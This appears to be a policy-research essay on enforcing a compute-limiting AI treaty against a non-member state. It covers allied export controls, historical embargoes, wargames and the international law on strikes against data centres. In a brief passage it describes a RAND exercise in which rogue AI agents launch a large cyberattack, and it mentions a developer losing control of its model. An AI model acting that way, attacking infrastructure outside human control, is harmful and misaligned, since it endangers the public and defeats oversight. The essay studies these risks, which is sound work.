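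Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state-owned newspaper *Global Times*, replied on 4 September in *If the US Military Strikes Chinese Data Centres, Hit Back at Targets on Its Soil* (Hu, 2026). He wrote that China should treat an attack as a declaration of war and strike American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then the American mainland with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

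Hu noted that officials on both sides avoid discussing such a confrontation in public. He is retired and wrote as a private citizen, so his post is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. But his plan shows how quickly a reply could become more dangerous than the first strike. American satellites and radar could not tell whether an approaching missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the president would have about half an hour to decide how to respond.

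Stokes thought cyberattacks would be safer and wrote that they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). That is plausible for a brief disruption but less certain for an attack that wrecks a large data centre. American policy treats a severe cyberattack on the United States as potentially much more serious.

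Hu (2026) returned to the subject on 9 September, in *The Americans Are Really Worried*. By then a senior CIA official had announced wider spying on China and called its private technology companies legitimate targets, and three American agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying American models. Hu saw these events and Stokes's report as parts of one campaign, and told readers that American threats were more than talk. He still wanted the two countries to communicate, but also wanted China to prepare for the most extreme things the United States might do. In a crisis, Chinese officials might also connect a think-tank report with a spy agency's speech, even if American officials saw the two as unrelated.

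One American's suggestion led Hu, an influential Chinese commentator, to call for more nuclear weapons, whereas supporters of MAIM hope that threats will make each side more cautious. Hu said he wanted to make Americans afraid even to consider a strike, so that there would be no war.

### What exercises have found

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND scenario in which people play senior American officials advising the president during an AI crisis. Players first read intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government help after passing a test that it said proved it had built AGI.

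Players disagreed about how much it would matter if China developed advanced AI first. Those who expected the winner to gain a lasting advantage took riskier options more seriously, including some that could make a crisis with China less stable. They also wanted to act so fast that the government would have to skip its normal procedures. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. All players had to judge technical claims about AI that they could not easily check.

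Another RAND report titled *Infinite Potential* covers Robot Insurgency, an exercise in the same series in which players had to respond to a huge cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. According to RAND's summary, identifying the attacker was one of the main things players needed to do before they could choose an international response. The culprits were rogue AI agents, so a government that blamed a rival would have retaliated against a country that had done nothing. Covert sabotage of State N's chips could cause the same kind of mistake.

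In 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues also reported that AI races were destabilising in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. They drew on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions.

RAND has studied preventive attack more directly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that could tempt a state to attack before a rival obtains AGI. According to a summary in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the paper finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark saw a dilemma in this, because explaining AI's potential to leaders could itself make an attack more likely. The Two Moonshots results fit that worry, though the players' decisions had no real consequences.

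Six runs provide very little evidence about how often real leaders would choose to attack. Even if none of the six groups had recommended a strike, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. It would take 59 runs with no group recommending a strike to bring that limit below 5%. All the players were advising the American president, so the exercise also could not test how Beijing would respond.

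One article in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, argues that a wargame played only once or twice can show how and why people decide, as well as what they choose. Another article there calls for wargames designed like experiments, with controlled conditions and enough runs to test a hypothesis. Researchers could do this for a compute treaty by giving many groups the same account of State N's programme and changing only whether treaty members hacked its data centre or bombed it. A separate team would need to play State N, preferably with people who know how its government makes decisions.

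## Would allies hold together?

Diplomatic containment works only if every country that could sell or rent chips to State N cooperates. State N's orders are tiny by industry standards, so one large supplier could fill all of them. A country that hosts data centres could undo the embargo by renting State N 163 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in 180 days. Suppose ten countries could supply or host State N, and each has a 95% chance of refusing for a year. If they decide independently, there is only a 60% chance that all ten refuse. To raise that to 95%, each country would need a 99.5% chance of refusing.

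A strike needs only one willing government. If five countries could destroy State N's data centre and each has a 10% chance of deciding to, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. Both calculations are rough because governments watch one another before deciding, but they show why containment depends most on the least willing partner and interdiction on the most willing one. An attacker may also need an ally's airfields or intelligence. After the strike, the attacker needs the suppliers' cooperation again to keep State N from replacing what was destroyed.

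### The countries that make the tools

The Netherlands has usually followed American policy on chipmaking tools, though often late and after negotiation. It has kept ASML from sending extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In January 2023 it and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict other tools. That September it began to require licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, which use an older technology than extreme ultraviolet but can still make fairly advanced chips. A year later it took over the licensing of two older immersion models that the United States had already restricted without waiting for Dutch agreement.

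Machines already in China have caused more disagreement. They need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, so a supplier can degrade a factory by withdrawing service years after selling it the equipment. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, though its Dutch staff could continue. When American officials pressed the Dutch government to restrict servicing too, Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said in August 2024 that he would also weigh ASML's economic interests. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales that year, about €10 billion.

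Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, without naming China. When Washington asked for tighter controls in 2024, Chinese officials reportedly threatened to retaliate, and Toyota worried that it would lose access to minerals it needed for its cars. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

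South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that depend on American chipmaking tools. The United States gave them open-ended permission to import those tools in 2023, withdrew it in August 2025, and then replaced it with one-year approvals. This dependence gives Washington strong leverage over both companies, but it also gives South Korea a reason to oppose stricter rules. South Korea has not adopted tool controls as extensive as those of the Netherlands or Japan.

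Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. Before that, TSMC had made processors for another Chinese company, and these ended up in Huawei's AI chips. American officials think TSMC made more than two million of these processors, according to CSIS, which is far more than a front company working for State N would need. TSMC stopped the shipments when it found out, so the problem was poor checking rather than disloyalty.

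China does not accept that Taiwan is a state, so a compute treaty that gives China a veto would probably not give Taiwan a seat, even though the embargo would depend on TSMC. The members would have to rely on Taiwan to enforce rules it had no formal part in writing.

In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (July 2026), Chen and Tozzi still urged the United States to rally its partners behind tool controls, more than three years after the deal with the Netherlands and Japan.

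### The November 2026 pact

The broadest attempt to organise these countries is Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. It began in December 2025 with eleven signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. By summer 2026 it included 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, as Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean defends the initiative but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

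On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine of these partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) sets out the contents from the State Department's announcement. The declaration covers two kinds of assets:

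- Sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials and know-how. The concern is that a hostile buyer or thief could gain a large military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
- Critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, whose disruption or hostile control could seriously harm the signatories.

The signatories promise to identify these assets in a common way and to enforce their national policies more strongly. They also propose five working groups, including ones on supply-chain cooperation and on security and resilience. But each government still decides which exports to license, so a country that did not regard State N as hostile could sign in good faith and keep selling to it.

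The Netherlands was not among the ten, although it had joined Pax Silica in June. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign the following week, according to iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site citing the *Financial Times*. Ten days after the signing, a Chinese state newspaper still counted only nine partners. Taiwan was not among the ten either, so the declaration does not cover ASML or TSMC, though the Dutch and Taiwanese governments already restrict sales to China.

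Its purpose also differs from that of a compute treaty. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the initiative's founding text, treats AI as a source of long-term prosperity and predicts rising demand for energy and minerals. At the June summit, American officials launched a further declaration that favoured growth over restrictions, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026). They also announced Pax Pass, a platform to ease the movement of valuable AI goods between partners. Customs officers could use such a system to spot cargo that no partner had vouched for, so parts of the initiative could support a treaty. But governments that joined to get more AI have not agreed to limits on it.

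China's response was critical but mild. On 16 November, reporters asked whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between the two presidents. The spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication. Mao also called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*). Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) was sharper. It accused the signatories of blockading the supply chain and warned that their own companies would lose markets if China were excluded. Neither statement threatened a particular country. Beijing may have wanted a calm summit, or may have judged that a declaration without binding duties did not need an answer.

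### Data-centre hosts

Governments that host data centres want both American chips and Chinese customers, but Washington has been trying to make them choose between the two countries. In *Pax Silica* (August 2026), Stanciuc reported on a draft American letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. A treaty led by both powers would remove the need to choose, which may be its greatest attraction for countries in South-East Asia and the Gulf.

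Malaysia shows how little freedom of action a country can have. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but the ministry withdrew the statement a day later. In July Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice. The permits help catch smugglers, but they do not stop Malaysian data centres from renting their chips to foreign customers, and the income from those rentals helped attract the investment.

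Singapore's government said in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. It said it would enforce multilateral controls, and that it did not want companies using Singapore to evade unilateral ones. The same month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. If Singapore signed the treaty, enforcing the controls would become its own legal obligation. That would give it a stronger basis for cutting off State N's access to compute, as well as for prosecuting false declarations.

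Singapore also signed the San Francisco Declaration, and four days later the United States announced licence requirements for advanced chips going there. A host has little reason to cooperate if it gets the same treatment either way.

The Gulf monarchies have received more for their alignment. G42, an Emirati AI company, removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and in 2025 the US government backed a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates and Qatar signed the November declaration, but Saudi Arabia, which also wants to become a centre for AI, did not. These countries can rent out large amounts of compute, so inspectors would need to see their customer records as well as their chips. They are also within range of Iranian drones, which gives them their own reason to be wary of interdiction.

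### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

Western governments ran a much stricter system during the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan and nearly all of NATO. They met in Paris and kept common lists of restricted goods. All members had to agree to add an item to a list or to allow an exception for a particular sale. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors, and each member enforced the lists under its own law.

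The unanimity rule made exports of listed goods hard to approve, but it did not prevent arguments about which goods to list. For some years the members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the stricter rules for China in 1957, and most other members followed. By the late 1970s, the United States itself was asking for more exceptions than any other member.

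The United States could not always make allied companies follow its rules. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts. These governments wanted the gas and the jobs, and they did not accept that an American licence gave Washington authority over their factories. Reagan lifted the measure in November.

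The most famous breach began around the same time. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers with great precision. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. Export papers described the machines as a simpler model, and Japanese officials approved the export. The first machines arrived in Leningrad in the early 1980s. In December 1985 an employee of the trading company that handled the deal reported it to CoCom, but Japanese investigators at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. The scandal became public only in 1987.

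The main contract was worth about $17 million, very little compared with the trade at stake. A Japanese court gave two managers suspended sentences and fined the company ¥2 million. The US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years, and both Japan and Norway tightened their controls. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, though sceptics pointed out that the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines could have had much effect.

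CoCom therefore learned of the breach from an informant, years too late to recover anything. If a similar breach supplied all of State N's chips for four years before anyone acted, the state would obtain 48,000 chips. A chip treaty could do better by counting chips at the factory and checking where they went, but its members would lack the common enemy that held CoCom together. CoCom dissolved in March 1994, little more than two years after the Soviet Union did. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, included Russia and left members free to approve sales that others had refused.

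### Who pays for the embargo?

An embargo protects every member, including one that breaks it. This free-rider problem grows with the amount a supplier can earn by selling. At about $31,000 for an H100, State N's 12,000 chips a year cost around $375 million. If half of that is profit, a country that sells gains about $190 million a year and bears only its own share of the added danger. If it expects that share to be a tenth, self-interest alone will stop it from selling only if it thinks the sales would do the world more than $1.9 billion of harm a year.

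A treaty could strengthen the temptation to sell to State N. Members that had agreed to limit their clusters would order fewer chips, so TSMC and the memory companies might have idle production lines. State N's order would look more valuable to them than it does in a boom. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose much more from the fall in members' demand than from the embargo on State N, so an offer that covered only their losses from the embargo might not keep them loyal.

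Compensation for business lost with State N would be cheap. If ten members split the $190 million equally, each would pay $19 million a year. A larger precedent dates from 1990, when a group of mostly rich countries pledged more than $10 billion to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which were losing trade because of the crisis over Iraq. Compensating the Netherlands for an embargo on China would cost far more, since ASML's sales to China in 2024 were worth about thirty times State N's annual chip bill. Companies would also have an incentive to exaggerate the orders they had turned down.

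MIRI proposes that richer members help pay for monitoring. This would help a small host that cannot afford inspectors, but it would not compensate a company that has lost a customer. Richer members might need to pay for both the monitoring and the lost sales.

Common licensing is meant to prevent one member from taking business that another has refused. If an American toolmaker gives up a Chinese customer and a Japanese rival makes the same sale, the United States is no more secure. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading suppliers in 2024. It also found that differences between national rules had let foreign companies make sales forbidden to American ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group partly addresses this problem by having members tell each other when they refuse a sale. The others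 are supposed to consult the member that refused before approving a similar one.

The MIRI draft's presumption against chip sales to non-members goes further. A company could still lie about its customer, as Toshiba Machine did, but no government could defend a sale to State N by saying that a competitor would have made it instead.

### What allies did about past strikes

Attackers' allies have often refused to help before a strike and imposed mild penalties afterward. Israel bombed Osirak in June 1981 without telling the United States. The United States voted for a UN Security Council resolution that strongly condemned the raid, after making sure it contained no sanctions. It also held back deliveries of F-16 fighters, the type Israel had used, for about two months and reduced Israel's access to satellite pictures.

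In 2007 Israel showed the Bush administration its evidence about the Syrian reactor and asked the United States to destroy it. American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. President Bush proposed diplomacy instead. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, rejected that, and Israel attacked the reactor on its own in September. The United States kept Israel's secret for months afterwards.

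South Korea had more to lose in 1994, when American officials were considering a strike on Yongbyon, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. By his own later account, President Kim Young-sam told President Clinton that he would not commit a single South Korean soldier to a war with North Korea. Japan's support was also uncertain, because its officials doubted that Japanese law allowed all the help American forces wanted. The United States had the aircraft to attack, but it could hardly fight the war that might follow without either country.

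European governments did not join Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 or punish Israel for it, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates condemned the attack. At the end of August, Britain, France and Germany helped contain Iran by starting the procedure that restored UN sanctions a month later.

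Allies resisted the larger war in 2026 more openly. In January, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates said they would not let anyone use their airspace or territory to attack Iran. Britain refused to let the United States use its bases for the first American strikes on 28 February, but allowed it to use them for limited attacks on Iranian missile sites after Iran began retaliating across the region. Spain refused altogether, and President Trump threatened to cut off trade with it. Iran attacked Saudi Arabia and the Emirates anyway, and the Gulf governments turned their criticism on Iran.

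These reactions depended a good deal on geography. South Korea and the Gulf states, which were within easy range of the target, tried to prevent an attack, while distant allies could condemn it briefly or look away. State N's neighbours would probably object to a strike for the same reason, and some might also host the rented chips that members wanted to cut off. Members that struck despite a neighbour's objections would then need its help to stop State N from renting replacement compute.

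### When the United States or China protects the offender

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China each a veto, which can help containment because either can block a sale of chipmaking equipment. But the veto also lets either protect an offender from any penalty that needs the Executive Council's agreement.

Suppose a Chinese company starts selling State N 1,000 chips a month, and Beijing denies it or calls it a civilian project. China could block any finding against itself or the company. The United States could impose its own sanctions, or claim that State N was close to a prohibited run and use force under Article XII, which requires no vote. China would have to decide whether the U.S. response was a measured action, which it had promised not to respond to, or an unjustified attack on a partner. The council could not settle the question, because each side could block the other's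 answer.

The same could happen in reverse if the United States protected an ally such as Israel or one of the Gulf states. In either case, leaving the treaty in protest would be unattractive, because a power that left would have to give up its large clusters and so lose more than the cheat. A protesting power would be more likely to stay and ignore the rules.

The UN's experience with North Korea suggests what might follow. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions after a series of missile tests. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. It can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate and cannot make China or Russia enforce the sanctions. A similar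 group could monitor State N, but it could do little to stop the chips if one of the two largest AI powers were outside the group.

Drafters could reduce the problem by writing the treaty so that a veto keeps penalties in place instead of blocking them. Under the 2015 Iran deal, UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use a veto to stop them. A compute treaty could similarly cut off State N's suppliers once inspectors reported a forbidden sale, and restore trade only when both powers agreed.

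This would make sanctions relief harder to promise, because either power could keep the sanctions in place after State N had complied. State N would then have less reason to comply. A protector could also ignore an automatic rule. When the sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, Russia and China said the sanctions had no legal force.

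## What does international law allow?

State N does not break international law by building data centres. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no duties for a state without its written consent (Articles 34 and 35). The United States never ratified the convention but accepts most of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they must.

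An earlier version of the MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would reserve AI chips for members. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. Legally, the chip restriction is a promise among members not to supply State N, so it cannot make State N's 5,000 chips illegal.

A compute ceiling could bind State N if it became customary law. That would require nearly uniform practice among states, and a state that objected from the start would usually be exempt. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons.

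Members also cannot use or threaten force to make State N join. Article 52 of the convention voids any treaty that a state concludes because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Economic pressure does not void a treaty, although some developing countries wanted the article to cover it.

A former member is in a different position because it agreed to give up its large clusters before leaving. If it left with 100,000 chips, it would still be in breach of that duty. Members could then take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal but are allowed in response to another state's breach if they are proportionate and involve no force. Members could also dispute whether the state had left the treaty. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

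### Refusing to sell

States have no general duty to trade with one another. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled that an American embargo on Nicaragua did not violate customary international law, though it did break a friendship treaty between the two countries. Members would therefore have to check their existing treaties with State N before restricting trade.

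If State N belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), WTO rules forbid most bans on exports to it, with an exception for measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. The exception covers nuclear materials, goods that directly or indirectly supply armed forces, and measures taken in wartime or another international emergency. The United States holds that only the government using the exception can judge whether it applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and decided for itself whether there was an emergency. Treaty members could argue that AI chips indirectly supply State N's army, which is more plausible when the buyer is a defence ministry than when it is a university.

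A WTO complaint would probably not stop chip controls in practice. China filed one against the American controls in December 2022, but a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which stopped hearing cases in 2019.

Members can also refuse visas and, subject to their other treaties, close their banks to State N's companies. Freezing its central bank's reserves is more doubtful, because states have immunity in one another's courts and many lawyers think this immunity protects those reserves. Western governments could defend their 2022 freeze of Russia's reserves as a countermeasure against the invasion of Ukraine, but State N has done nothing comparable.

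Sanctions are most disputed when they apply to companies in third countries. The United States restricts some foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, and it threatens to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they deal with its targets. Its claim to decide who may use its own banks is fairly strong, but its claim is weaker when it treats a sale between two foreign companies as a breach of American law, as it did in 1982 with equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Since 1996 the European Union has forbidden its companies to obey certain American sanctions, and China adopted similar rules in 2021. A compute treaty would avoid much of this dispute because each member would ban sales under its own law, but the dispute would return if a supplier country stayed outside the treaty.

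### Self-defence and imminence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The Charter has two exceptions: the Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers disagree about whether a state has to wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defence. The usual starting point is the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States, set the ship on fire and killed an American. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show that its need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments now accept that a state may strike first on roughly those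 terms, which lawyers call anticipatory or pre-emptive self-defence. A preventive attack, against a danger that may arise later, does not qualify.

Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, defends a looser test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this test, a state may strike if its opponent has committed itself to attacking, is able to attack, and will otherwise be impossible to stop in time. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive, and he finds no legal basis for it without Security Council authorization.

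| When a state may use force | State N, adding 1,000 chips a month | A former member training on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Only after an armed attack | No | No |
| When an attack is about to begin | No | No |
| At the last chance to stop a committed attacker | No, because there is no sign of a planned attack and members have time for other measures | Only with evidence that it meant to attack and soon could |
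| Whenever a grave danger may develop | Perhaps | Yes |

Most international lawyers consider the last of these positions legally untenable, according to an article by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic that Middle East Eye cites.

### From Osirak to Iran

Israel called its 1981 raid on Osirak self-defence. In *Resolution 487* (1981) the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States held that a country's military capacity to injure or destroy another is not enough to justify force, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by the former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane.

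The resolution also recognised every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes, as long as this was consistent with accepted aims of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. State N could rely on that right. Members could answer that a compute treaty with nearly universal support had created a similar accepted aim. They could add that Iraq, unlike State N, had let inspectors in and satisfied them. But State N never promised to accept inspections.

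Israel had a better legal case for attacking Iran in June 2025. Iran's leaders had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction, and the day before the attack the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties. Schmitt thought lawyers could reasonably argue either side. He would allow a state more leeway when its survival is at stake, and he pointed out that the ICJ declined in 1996 to rule out even the use of nuclear weapons in that situation.

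Terry Gill, a professor of military law, rejected the claim in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). Iran had shown no open sign of preparing a nuclear attack, and its talks with the United States were continuing. Another article in Just Security points out that Israel's letter to the Security Council did not expressly claim self-defence. The article adds that a breach of safeguards is a matter for the Council and does not entitle one state to attack another.

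The United States claimed that it was defending itself and Israel in the 2026 war, in a letter quoted by McBrien in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* (2026). In April the State Department's legal adviser added that the attack was the latest round of an existing war, so the United States did not have to show again that force was necessary. Finucane replied in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) that President Trump had announced the "Official END" of that war in June 2025. He also objected that capturing one soldier can legally start an armed conflict, so the existence of a conflict cannot show who had the right to use force. If governments accepted the American argument, a state could cite a single exchange of fire with State N to justify every later strike on its chips.

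The Security Council treated the American and Israeli strikes very differently from the Osirak raid. In March 2026 it condemned Iran's attacks on Jordan and the Gulf states by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026). The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, as AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reported. The United States could have vetoed any resolution that condemned them.

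Gill does not think such silence changes the law. Nearly all states would have to accept a right to use force against weapons programmes before it became law, and so far only a few have. But he notes that governments have sometimes tolerated illegal force, as with the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and perhaps the Israeli raid on Syria in 2007. In those cases a negotiated settlement was almost impossible, and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required. Members that bombed State N's chips after talks had failed might hope for the same tolerance, but they could not count on it.

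### Does self-defence cover superintelligence?

Article XII of the MIRI draft bases Protective Actions on self-defence and calls them "pre-emptive", but most would be preventive by the usual definitions. Members may agree to presume that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, but their presumption is not evidence that State N intends to attack anyone.

The danger MIRI fears most, a developer losing control of its model, is also not an attack in the ordinary sense, and the developer's government might be as surprised as everyone else. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, considers whether a state can breach Article 2(4) without intending to. If it can, harm done by a runaway AI might count as a use of force by State N. Members would still have to show that the harm was imminent and that only force could prevent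 it.

MIRI's best reply is that a right of self-defence is of little use if a state must wait for a first attack that would kill everyone. Schmitt allows states leeway when their survival is threatened, which supports this reply. But he applied that leeway to a country whose leaders had threatened another, and to a weapon whose effects nobody doubts, whereas experts still disagree about whether superintelligence could kill everyone.

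The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite in the draft do not supply the missing legal basis. The UN sanctions on Iran had the Security Council's authority. Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 show what governments have been willing to do, but their legality is doubtful or disputed.

Members might instead plead necessity, a defence for a state that breaks a rule because it has no other way to avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked outside British territorial waters, to limit an oil spill, and no state protested. But necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside, and lawyers widely consider the ban on aggressive force to be such a norm.

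If a court read Article XII as permission for illegal attacks, the whole treaty could be void, including the chip register and the training limits. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it, and Article 44 does not let states save the remaining clauses. The drafters could reduce that risk by adding that members may use force only as the Charter allows, although Article XII would then add little to the rights members already have.

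The treaty's members promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression, but that promise cannot remove State N's right to defend itself against an unlawful strike, or the right of an ally outside the treaty to help it.

### Ships, aircraft and hackers

On the high seas, normally only the country whose flag a ship flies may stop it. The law of the sea lets a foreign warship board in a few cases, such as piracy, slave trading or a ship without a nationality, but carrying AI chips is not one of them. The flag state can also consent to a boarding. The United States has boarding agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries with large ship registries that cover weapons of mass destruction and related goods, and treaty members could negotiate similar ones for chips. The Proliferation Security Initiative depends on the same kind of consent.

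Members can search cargo in their own ports and seize it under their own law. They can also close their airspace to State N's cargo flights, but the main aviation treaty forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A naval blockade is a use of force.

The law on cyber operations is less settled, as Martynova (2025) notes in *Article 51 and cyberspace*. Most governments would treat a hack that physically destroyed chips as a use of force, as they would a bomb with the same effect. In 2013, experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre concluded that Stuxnet was a use of force. Ruining a training run without physical damage is probably not a use of force, but it may still be illegal. International law forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other is free to decide, and State N is free to decide whether to train a model.

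Governments disagree about whether milder intrusions are illegal. France holds that a cyberattack on its systems can violate its sovereignty even if it coerces nobody, while Britain does not recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. No general treaty forbids peacetime spying, so members could probably watch State N's data centre with less legal risk than they could tamper with it.

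### When is a data centre a military target?

Once fighting starts, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, even if one side had no right to start the war. A civilian building becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its use or purpose, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) applies this test to Iran's strikes on Amazon.

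ICT4Peace concludes that a data centre processing military intelligence could qualify as a military target, but that public evidence does not show the Amazon sites did. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely civilian and that attacking them was therefore unlawful. The Intercept (2026) reports that legal scholars say military use of the cloud can turn data centres into targets, but it also found no public evidence of what these sites were used for.

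State N's data centre would be a lawful target if the state used it to plan air raids. The case for targeting it is much weaker if it is used to train a civilian model that treaty members consider dangerous, because the test concerns military action, not danger in general. A firm plan to give the finished model to the army might be enough to make the data centre a lawful target.

Attacking a lawful target can still be illegal. An attacker must take precautions, and must call off a strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That harm can extend far beyond the building. An accidental fire at a French data centre in 2021 took 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). The MIRI draft is laxer than the law of war, because members would have to minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical,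 subject to mission requirements", while the legal limit applies whatever the mission requires.

### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council can lawfully authorise measures that treaty members cannot take alone. It may act against any threat to peace, even if no attack is imminent, and its binding decisions apply to every UN member. It could order all states to stop selling chips to State N, order State N to admit inspectors, or authorise force. It sanctioned North Korea in 2006, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT three years earlier. In 2017 it called on states to inspect suspicious North Korean ships on the high seas, but still only with the flag state's consent.

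A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A coalition led by the United States and China would still need Russia, Britain and France not to use their vetoes. In April 2026, a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz won eleven votes but failed because China and Russia vetoed it, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).

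The MIRI draft lets members use force without the UN Security Council's approval. The UN's position under Kofi Annan, quoted in Iranians.global's *Expert Opinions*, was stricter. It held that governments with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Council, and that if the Council refused, they would by definition have time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment before asking again. Members would probably have that time with State N, but a former member with 100,000 chips could finish a 5×10^26 FLOP run in under five months, so a veto might use up much of the time they had left.

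## When should a government move from containment to interdiction?

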